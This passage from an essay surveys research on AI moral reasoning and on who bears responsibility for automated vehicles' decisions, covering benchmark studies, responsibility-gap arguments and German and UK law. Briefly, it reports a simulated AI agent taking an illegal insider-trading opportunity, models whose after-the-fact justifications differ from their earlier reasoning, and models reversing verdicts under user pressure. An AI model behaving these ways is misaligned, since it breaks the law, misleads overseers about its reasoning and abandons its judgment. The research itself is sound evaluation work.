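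Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for a similar gap in moral reasoning by giving 13 language models six well-known dilemmas. In one, a man called Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Another AI model then sorted the answers into the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At the lowest stages people reason about punishment and their own interests, at the middle ones about other people's expectations and the law, and at the highest about abstract principles such as human dignity.

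About half of human adults reason mostly at stage 4, which centres on law and social order, and only about a fifth reach stages 5 and 6. By contrast, 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), averaged 5.17. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference, and the average stage hardly varied between dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the development that normally produces such thinkers.

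The high scores suggest that the style is easy to pick up, but the study infers too much from them. It treats models that stay at one stage across different dilemmas as giving identical answers, yet two answers that both appeal to principles can recommend different things for different reasons. A human philosopher might also score 5 or 6 on all six dilemmas. And a machine doesn't have to grow up as a person does to treat a cyclist's fear as a reason.

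A more relevant comparison is between the models' arguments and their choices, which were fairly strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some models, though, gave high-minded arguments alongside choices that seemed to fit lower-stage reasoning. This gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the largest models trained specifically to reason. Kohlberg's scheme is poorly suited to measuring the gap, because he scored people's reasons and not their choices, and someone at almost any stage can say that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't. The result is a warning that a model's choices can fail to match its arguments, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

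### Knowing what matters and noticing it

Researchers disagree about how good language models are at moral reasoning, and part of the disagreement is about what the models should have to do for themselves. Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with six models. In each experiment, hundreds of members of the public compared pairs of answers without being told who or what had written them, and chose which was better at tasks such as identifying the morally important features of a case.

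The first experiment used 12 published cases. In one, a nurse is deciding whether to introduce a digital record system, and the text includes the fact that some elderly patients feel uncomfortable with it and miss the personal touch. No model did significantly worse than ordinary people on any question, and several did better. For the second experiment, the team used 12 unpublished cases, removed morally loaded words and left in irrelevant details. Three of the six models were significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered in these cases.

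The differences were modest. The researchers expressed each model's performance as a number β, from which one can work out how often its answer would beat the human one:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won about 53% of comparisons on the published cases in the first experiment (β = 0.14) and about 41% on the new cases in the second (β = −0.35). The other three models, including GPT-4o, did about as well as people on the new cases.

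The cases in the second experiment were both new and untidy, so the models may have done worse because they couldn't pick out what mattered, or because they could no longer draw on discussions of the same cases in their training data. The researchers also selected the best human answer for each case, which gave the humans an advantage. All six models are now old. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people, which may mean that the public can't recognise expert moral reasoning, or that the philosophers weren't much better at moral reasoning.

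Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since argued that flaws in the tests partly explain other poor results. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a large set of written dilemmas. Each dilemma has a rubric in which human experts list 10 to 30 things a good answer should do. Leading models' answers had typically done only 60 to 75% of these.

Zhu and Lazar pointed out that the people had written rubrics while the models had written essays, and nobody puts every relevant consideration into an essay. So they had the models write rubrics too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, rubrics by three leading models contained 83.6 to 89.0% of what was in the human ones. Rubrics by four small models contained 81.2 to 86.2%, although those models' essays had scored below 60%. Points found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered points found only in the human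 rubrics by more than two to one. Many of the models' extra points were about how to argue, such as separating facts from assumptions, and some people wouldn't count those as moral considerations.

They also found that 44% of the human criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own standards. Some combined several demands or required the answer to make a point in a particular way. After GPT-5.4 rewrote them and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

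This is a fair criticism of the original scores, but the new ones have problems too. More general criteria are easier to meet. On the rewritten test, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. Either small models are good at this or the test has become too easy to distinguish them from large ones. The comparison of rubrics also gives a model credit for including what the experts included but doesn't penalise it for adding things that don't matter, so a long enough list will score well.

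The two studies can both be right. Language models seem able to identify what matters morally when a written case sets out the facts, but they have been less reliable at picking it out of a mass of detail. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write excellent rubrics and still fail in messier settings, and that their results don't show whether it reaches its verdicts for the right reasons. They also cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

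### Consistent verdicts and good defences

Researchers can test a model's consistency without deciding which verdicts are correct. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) gave nine models three simulated jobs. In the first, the model monitors a chemical leak and has to decide whether to intervene without approval. In the second, it has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it works for a financial company and can either tell a customer directly how the company uses personal data or send a link to the policy.

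The researchers wrote each scenario in five different wordings, with the same facts and figures, and at five levels of seriousness. They scored the models on four conditions:

- Stability (S): rewording the scenario doesn't change the verdict.
- Monotonicity (M): as the stakes rise, the verdict may change, but it doesn't go back and forth.
- Decisiveness (D): the model doesn't give opposite verdicts to the same prompt about half the time.
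- Pareto viability (P): when everyone affected wants the same option and everyone in authority permits it, the model chooses it.

The overall score is (S × M × D × P)^¼, with a negative P counted as zero. Multiplying the scores limits how far good results elsewhere can make up for one serious failure. A model that scores 0.9 on three conditions and 0.1 on the fourth gets about 0.52 overall, compared with an ordinary average of 0.7.

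No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict rates differed by 99 percentage points between two wordings of one scenario at the same level of seriousness. Eight of the nine models had at least one such gap of more than 50 points. Doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the financial company.

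The models did much better on monotonicity. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9, so their verdicts usually either stayed the same or moved steadily in one direction as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when it cost a little more and in 2% when it would have taken half the customer's pension. We would hope for this change from a model that treats her poverty as a reason, although the wording of a scenario can outweigh it.

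A model can score well without having good judgment, though. Several smaller models did very well on the chemical leak by making the same choice however bad the leak became. Libert and colleagues recognise that training models to raise this score could make them rigid. They also acknowledge that three jobs are a small sample.

A model's decisions can change with a technical setting such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. In another simulation, which Libert and colleagues used as a check, an AI agent has an opportunity for illegal insider trading. DeepSeek V3.1 took it in 5% of runs at a temperature of 0 and 53% at 0.6. Adjusting the temperature to make a model's prose livelier could therefore also change how often it breaks the law.

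In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), the same three researchers, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, tested how well the same nine models defend their verdicts on 200 dilemmas with no obvious answer. A judge model identified the type of argument in each answer and asked the standard critical questions for that type. If an answer appealed to consequences, for example, the judge might ask how likely they were. Two judge models then scored the replies, and a defence failed if it got the lowest mark on any main criterion.

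| Model | Consistency score (out of 1) | Largest gap between wordings (points) | Defences that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.75 | 88 | 11.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.73 | 55 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 99 | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.68 | 73 | 50.6% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.67 | 46 | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.66 | 86 | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 77 | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.61 | 75 | 4.3% |
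| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 97 | 1.0% |

GPT-5.4 was the best at defending its verdicts but the worst at keeping them consistent, which suggests that a good defence is poor evidence of a settled view. The two studies used different situations, so the table can't show whether GPT-5.4 would defend opposite verdicts on the same situation equally well. Claude's many failures may be less serious than they seem, because most of them came from qualifying a claim when the judge challenged it. That can be an honest response to a good objection, and the scoring doesn't separate those cases from other failures.

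Henselmans and colleagues also compared the reasoning that models wrote before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. In every model they could check, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, and in Llama 3.3 it did so in 42%. Appeals to consequences doubled, from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how much the earlier reasoning relied on consequences. For two models the researchers had only the developer's summary of the reasoning, and they couldn't compare GPT-5.4's reasoning at all because it was encrypted.

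They think the models' ability to answer critical questions is evidence that the models do more than imitate moral reasoning. This evidence is weak because the questions come from a published list and the dilemmas from a public dataset, so the models could have learned suitable answers from their training text.

### Pictures and physical scenes

The studies of language models used written cases, but a car has to work from what its sensors detect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested 23 vision-language models on moral questions about pictures. They then applied misleading pressure through the text or the picture, without changing the moral facts. On average, the models reversed their verdicts 40.3% of the time. Pressure through the text was more effective than changes to the picture, and some models changed their verdicts in more than 90% of cases when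 a user kept disagreeing.

That average probably overstates how unsteady the models would be in ordinary use, because the researchers were trying to mislead them. In the test with the disagreeing user, they also counted a failure if a model gave way in any of up to five rounds. The models were fairly small and anyone can download them, and the companies' largest models might do better. But giving way to pressure is a relevant weakness in a car that takes spoken requests, because a passenger could keep saying "just go round her" without giving the car a new reason to pass the cyclist.

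Some evidence also suggests that moral skill with text doesn't carry over well to physical situations. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a 2025 test by Rezaei and colleagues that shows first-person video and asks which norms apply in the scene. The best vision-language models did far worse than people, though newer models may have closed some of that gap. The test is still closer to driving than any written dilemma, because the model has to work out the facts from the video instead of reading them.

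### What carries over to systems that steer

None of these studies tested the software in a commercial robotaxi. Results about written arguments have very little bearing on an end-to-end model that produces no text. They are more relevant to vision-language-action models, which may have learned something about moral considerations from the text in their training. That knowledge may not survive further training on driving, and even if it does, it may not affect the steering.

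The models' sensitivity to wording might be less of a problem in a car, because developers can give the driving model the same instructions every time. However, a model that writes its own description of the road can vary the wording itself. It might write "a cyclist is ahead" on one street and "a cyclist is blocking the lane" on another just like it. If the car's path depends on that text, the car could pass close to the second cyclist because of the difference in wording. A safety layer could prevent the most dangerous results, but it wouldn't make the underlying decisions more consistent.

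Most of these tests also record a single decision about a frozen scene, whereas a car must decide repeatedly. A model that looks cautious in such a test may therefore be likely to overtake on the road. Suppose it chooses to overtake a cyclist in 30% of runs. If the car queries the model every 5 seconds and each answer is independent of the last, the chance that the car will have pulled out within 25 seconds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, even if nothing about the cyclist or the road has changed. A human driver who has decided to wait normally keeps waiting until something gives her a reason to reconsider.

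## Whose judgment is it, the machine's or its makers'?

When an engineer raised the penalty for illegal driving from 5 to 6 in the invented planner, the car stopped overtaking the cyclist. It seems natural to say that the engineer made the moral judgment and the car carried it out. Some writers think that any moral judgment in an automated vehicle's decisions is one that people made earlier, when they chose the rules, weights, training data and limits.

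### The makers' judgment view

Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, argue that driverless cars have no moral agency and do not need it. People have already made most of the ethical choices that arise on the road, and they can make the rest. For example, a legislature has decided that cars must stop at stop signs, so a car has to obey the rule but does not need to deliberate about it.

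If the law leaves a choice open, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker, they want the car to follow its owner's values. They propose an "ethics bot", a program that works out a person's values from records of their behavior, because owners rarely change default settings. If an owner buys recycled paper and donates to an environmental group, the bot might have her car turn off its engine whenever it stops. The car does this without learning any moral theory, just as a smart thermostat observes a household for a week and then keeps the rooms at the temperature people seem to like. For rare emergencies that neither the law nor the bot covers, they propose letting chance decide who is harmed and having no-fault insurance compensate the victims.

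Etzioni and Etzioni accept that cars make choices in some sense, and they treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A hammer has none, a basic satnav has a little because it compares routes, and a car that draws its own conclusions from conflicting guidelines has much more. But people set the car's goals and can change it if they dislike the results. We would be horrified if someone rewired the brain of a driver who tailgates, but we don't object to reprogramming a car that does. That is a good reason to think we owe the car no respect, but it doesn't show that the car makes no judgments.

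The division between law and personal values works less well for the slow cyclist. The law on double lines requires the car to wait behind her, but it doesn't fully determine how closely the car may follow. Etzioni and Etzioni discuss a similar case, in which the law requires cars to yield to pedestrians and the ethics bot uses the owner's preferences to decide how much extra room to leave. But that room matters most to the pedestrian, who has no influence over those preferences. They reply that society leaves individuals only those choices it has ruled not significantly harmful. But legislators can overlook harms, and a cyclist's unease at being followed is easy to miss. If the car is a robotaxi, its owner is a company, whose preferences about delay are partly commercial.

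They concede that if people leave the loop altogether, machines will have to make moral decisions on their own and take at least some responsibility for them. They distinguish "AI partners", which assist people, from "AI minds", which replace them, and they count Google's plan for a car without a steering wheel among the minds. Waymo, which grew out of that Google project, now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its engineers and remote staff still oversee the cars, so people are arguably still in the loop, but then the view depends on how much those people actually decide.

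### The view applied to real designs

The view that the judgment is the makers' fits a hand-set penalty well. The car's decision to stay behind the cyclist can be traced to a number, and the number to someone who can be asked to defend it. But the engineer judged only a type of situation. She decided how many seconds of delay are as bad as crossing a double line, much as a legislator decides how serious an offence is without knowing who will commit it. Applying her decision takes only arithmetic when the formula has four terms, but if it has 50, the car might do something that surprises everyone who helped to set them, and it would be hard to say that they had judged that action to be right.

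An end-to-end model's behavior is harder to attribute to its makers' judgment. Suppose many of the recorded drivers hurried past wobbling cyclists to get the moment over with, and the network learned to do the same, so it now leaves nervous cyclists less room than calm ones. Nobody at the company chose this, and everyone there would reject it if they knew. Etzioni and Etzioni describe a car that is initially instructed to obey the speed limit, observes that other cars exceed it, and concludes that it should too. They call such a car a malfunctioning tool. But if it is malfunctioning, its speeding isn't what its makers judged to be right.

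van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, offer a useful way to describe the difference. They ask whether the constraints that people fix at design time determine the content of a machine's behaviour or only its form. They are mainly interested in robots that keep learning and set their own goals, and whose designers can't fully anticipate what they will learn. An end-to-end car is much more limited, because people give it its task. But recordings of drivers determine what it does around cyclists much more loosely than a penalty does.

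If the makers didn't make the judgment, the car may not have made it either. If a tree falls across the road and spares the cyclist, nobody has judged that she should live, and a pattern that a network picked up from its data could be as morally accidental as the tree's fall. To show that the car had judged, we would need evidence that it treated her unease as a reason. The car and its makers could also both have judged, as a driving instructor and a pupil can. The instructor may decide that cyclists need plenty of room and teach this to the pupil, who years later draws on that lesson in making their own judgment that a particular cyclist needs some.

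Even more people shape models that write out their reasoning, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo. NVIDIA wrote the labelling instructions, human labellers and other AI models supplied the explanations, and a vast number of other people wrote the text those AI models learned from. If the car writes that it is dropping back because the cyclist looks frightened, many of these people might agree, but none of them considered that cyclist. Suryana and colleagues point out that a staged system with human reasons built in preserves a link between the car's decision and what people intended. A network that generates its own reasons may lack that link.

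### The responsibility gap

If nobody foresaw what a car would do, it may be unfair to blame anyone for it. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher and former programmer, named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down her house, she is responsible, because she knew how candles work. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns doesn't fit either case, since neither its user nor its manufacturer can predict what it will do.

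In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias argues that programmers used to be "coders", who wrote every instruction and could find every mistake, but are becoming "creators" of software whose workings they can't check. He thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it will have to deal with cases in which nobody is responsible.

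Automated cars are somewhat easier to control than his lift. Developers usually train a driving network before it goes on the road, so they can test a fixed version of it. Researchers can also find and alter some of the patterns inside a network, which he thought impossible. Still, tests can't cover every cyclist a car might meet, so cars will sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't expect.

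In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. This weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. A company that puts thousands of cars on the road knows that some of the cars' decisions will be bad, even if it can't predict which. It has accepted that risk on other people's behalf and can be asked to justify doing so.

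Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, developed the argument for autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its sensors worked properly and it understood its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow thinks that here there is nobody to try:

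- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. And the more autonomous it is, the more its choices can depart from what they intended. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commanding officer would be responsible if the aircraft were like artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. But if it really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it.
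- Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that might move us to pity or remorse, and he doubts that any machine ever will.

He concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because respect for enemies requires that someone can answer for killing them. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but can't be held fully responsible for what they do.

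The requirement that someone be responsible for every death is much weaker in road traffic than in war. Societies already accept that some fatal crashes are nobody's fault, and insurance pays for them. Sparrow accepts accidents in war too, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. His argument would apply to automated cars only if the same were true of them.

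It is also unclear whether any machine could be, as Sparrow describes, independent enough to free its makers from blame but unable to bear any itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects his argument and that of Purves and his co-authors, and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could volunteer to take responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A car company's chief executive could do the same. An injured cyclist would then have someone to hold to account, but that wouldn't mean the executive had made the decision that injured her.

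Matthias has since come to see the problem as largely one of power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### Acting under supervision

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks these arguments wrongly assume that the machine acts alone. A device's unpredictability doesn't relieve its user of responsibility. Someone who switches on a dangerous machine, knowing that it acts at random, can be blamed for the damage it does. A responsibility gap arises only if the machine is an independent agent, and he argues that automated cars aren't.

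He describes agents by what they can do. A simple agent pursues a goal using information about its surroundings. A more capable one also obeys rules, and may do so under an authority that can stop it. A responsible agent can understand criticism of its actions and either defend or change them. An automated car pursues goals and follows traffic rules, and people can stop or modify it, but he thinks it can't discuss its reasons.

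This makes the car a little like a small child. If a child plays with her toys while her parents watch, she is acting on her own initiative. If they tell her to rake the leaves and make sure she does it properly, they are acting together with her, even if she does all the raking. Similarly, if an adult takes a child along to rob a bank and the child holds the gun, we blame the adult because he planned the robbery and is supervising it, even though the child does most of the work.

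Two crashes in 2016 show how Nyholm would apply this. In February, a Google test car drove into a bus, and Google admitted some responsibility. In May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man inside the car died. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks it makes sense to treat the human as responsible if that person is supervising the car and could take over, and to look to the engineers if they are the ones who monitor it and update its software.

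Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences determine how it drives, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works. For a robotaxi, the answer to nearly all of these questions is the company, since the passenger only chooses the destination. Privately owned cars are harder to assess because the owner decides where to go, while the manufacturer decides how the car gets there and can change this overnight with an update. Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility between them, and accepts that there could be a real gap in responsibility if people completely lost control of a machine.

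One could object that partners usually know they are working together, whereas a car doesn't. But if the car is only a tool, people are responsible for how they use it, so there is still no responsibility gap. Supervision can also be weak. The Tesla driver was supposed to be watching a system that made watching seem unnecessary, and an engineer who later fixes the software can't control what the car does before then. His claim that cars can't discuss their reasons is also out of date, because a model like Alpamayo can at least produce a defence in words.

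Even if Nyholm is right that people are responsible for what a car does under their supervision, it doesn't follow that they made its judgments. A supervised child raking leaves still decides which ones to leave under the hedge, and a junior doctor makes moral judgments all day under a consultant who can overrule her.

### Meaningful human control

The theory of Meaningful Human Control is an attempt to specify how people can remain responsible for a machine without steering it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), in response to worries about a responsibility gap. Its tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Its tracing condition requires that people can always trace what the system does back to at least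 one human who helped to design or operate it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that this person must understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

A car that drops back whenever a cyclist is uneasy meets the tracking condition in this respect, but it may fail the tracing condition if nobody at the company knows why it drops back. If an engineer fully understands a car that ignores cyclists' unease, and accepts responsibility for it, that car meets the tracing condition but fails to track a reason that matters.

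A car has to track several kinds of reasons. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, lists moral reasons such as respecting regulations, strategic ones such as getting home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones about steering. A car can track some of these but not others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* repeats an example from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci, in which a car slows, merges and yields at all the right moments but fails to act on its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

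People also disagree about whose reasons count. The passenger wants to reach her meeting, the cyclist wants the car gone, and the legislator wants it to stay in its lane. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes tracking as a way to uncover the human will behind a system, such as the will of its designers or of legislators, and warns that this method isn't value-neutral. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* raises a deeper problem. If the cyclist's discomfort is a reason for anyone to act, then a car that responds to it isn't tracking any particular person's reasons, so we can't infer from its good behaviour who is responsible for it.

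Meaningful Human Control borrows from Fischer and Ravizza's account of when a person controls her own actions. They required her decision-making to respond to reasons and to be her own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. Meaningful Human Control splits these requirements between the car and its makers, so that the car responds to reasons and a human takes responsibility. That is a good way to assign blame, but it leaves the car doing the part that most resembles moral judgment.

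Researchers have only begun to measure this kind of control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study in which people overtake on a two-lane road in a car that controls its own speed and helps with the steering. The study combines data on the drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. Collecting both makes sense because a driver can feel in control of a car that she couldn't stop in time.

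### Where the law puts the judgment

German law settles some of the hardest choices in advance. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have a system for avoiding and reducing harm. If the car can't avoid harming something, human life has the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. A manufacturer therefore can't program a car to spare the young at the expense of the old.

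This rule follows a federal ethics commission's 2017 report. The commission also rejected trading victims off against one another, but thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It doubted that any technical system could replace a responsible driver who has the moral capacity to judge a real dilemma correctly.

The statute also gives some judgments to a person. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself in a safe state, usually by stopping, and propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to allow it. A car behind a moving cyclist can continue lawfully, so it would follow her. But if she stopped and blocked the lane, the supervisor would decide whether the car could cross the line. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. The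 supervisor's decision is therefore not always final, although people decided when the car should refuse.

If the car injures someone, its registered keeper is liable even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The supervisor and the manufacturer can also be liable for their own failures, but the car itself is not liable.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on a general standard. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A company called the authorised self-driving entity must ensure that its vehicles keep meeting the requirements, and regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation. A person in the driving seat generally isn't criminally liable for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car properly signals the need to. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates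 the victim of a crash that an insured automated car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the 2024 Act's system fully working in the second half of 2027.

The "careful and competent" standard leaves much more to decide than a stop sign does, which is a problem for Etzioni and Etzioni's claim that the law has already made the decision. The cyclist in the *CARE-Drive* experiment was doing about 8 mph, so Britain's exception for slow cyclists would permit the car to pass her on a clear road but not require it to. The Act leaves the government, the company and eventually the courts to decide what a careful driver would do.

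Neither country's law shows that cars make no moral judgments. The owner of a dog that bites someone may have to pay, regardless of what the dog was thinking. Legislators wanted to hold someone responsible who could pay compensation and fix the problem, which a car can't do.

### What people attribute to machines

Ordinary people often hold machines to moral standards, though not always the ones they apply to each other. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 316 participants, about a runaway train in a mine. Either a repairman or a robot could divert the train, which would kill one miner and save several others. Participants expected the robot to divert it more strongly than they expected the repairman to, and blamed the robot more if it did nothing. In 2021 Takanori Komatsu, Malle and Matthias Scheutz reported similar patterns of blame among Japanese and American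 participants.

The difference varies by situation. In 2019 Malle and colleagues asked people whether a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone should launch a missile that would stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. More than 80% said yes for each of them, so people applied the same norm to all three, though they still distributed blame differently. But these figures exclude participants who were unwilling to judge the machines morally. Only 72% were willing to judge the AI and 51% the drone, so many people seem to have rejected the question.

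People who accept that machines can make moral decisions may still not want them to. In nine studies reported in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the results were good. The aversion was related to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advice, or describing it as more expert or more able to feel, reduced the aversion somewhat but didn't reliably remove it. In 2020 Bigman and Gray found that, when given the option, most people chose to have automated cars treat everyone's life equally, which is close to the German rule.

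In *Artificial virtue*, Gamez, Shank and colleagues (2020) tested whether people attribute character to machines. Participants read about a human or an AI that behaved well or badly in situations involving truth, justice, fear, wealth or honour, and judged how virtuous or vicious it was. They attributed both virtue and vice to the AI, but less strongly than to the human, and gave more varied and complicated explanations. The weaker ratings could support the view that the judgment belongs to the makers, since people may have been giving some of the credit and blame to whoever built the AI. They could equally mean that participants thought the AI was only partly capable of virtue.

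Blame for a crash also depends on who else was involved. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. If only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had, people blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automated systems. A company that insists its driver was "always in control" would benefit from the same tendency.

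### If standing depends on relationships

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think these results are more than facts about the people who took part, which is how most philosophers would treat them. Their relational view reverses the usual approach, which is to find out whether something has the right property, such as consciousness, and then decide how to treat it. On their view, people relate to others first, and those relationships help determine who has moral standing, which means counting morally in one's own right. People treat a neighbour as someone who matters without first checking whether she is conscious, which they could not do anyway. Gamez and colleagues conclude that, on such views, virtuous machines would belong to the moral community, though our relationships with them might still differ substantially from those with people.

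This view makes moral standing too easy to create, though it is a reasonable description of how people come to treat something as mattering. In 2000 Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed experiments in which people were polite to desktop computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even though they knew these were machines. If a manufacturer gave half its cars a warm voice and friendly headlights, people would probably feel closer to those cars, but it would be odd if that gave them higher moral standing than the other half, which run the same software.

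The relational view can also take moral standing away too easily. Most of the people around Huck Finn treated Jim as property, and they were wrong about him whatever their relationships with him. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel don't think a majority can make someone worthless by ignoring them, and they object to lists of required properties partly because such lists have been used to exclude people too. But it is hard to explain what Jim's neighbours got wrong without mentioning something about Jim himself, such as that he could suffer and had plans of his own.

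Moral standing is different from the ability to make moral judgments. A newborn baby has moral standing but can't make moral judgments. So even if people's affection for their cars gave those cars some standing, it wouldn't show that a car had treated a cyclist's fear as a reason to give her more room. If 90% of people said the car had judged that she needed more room, we would learn something about whom they will blame after a crash, but we would still have to test the car to find out whether it had noticed her fear.
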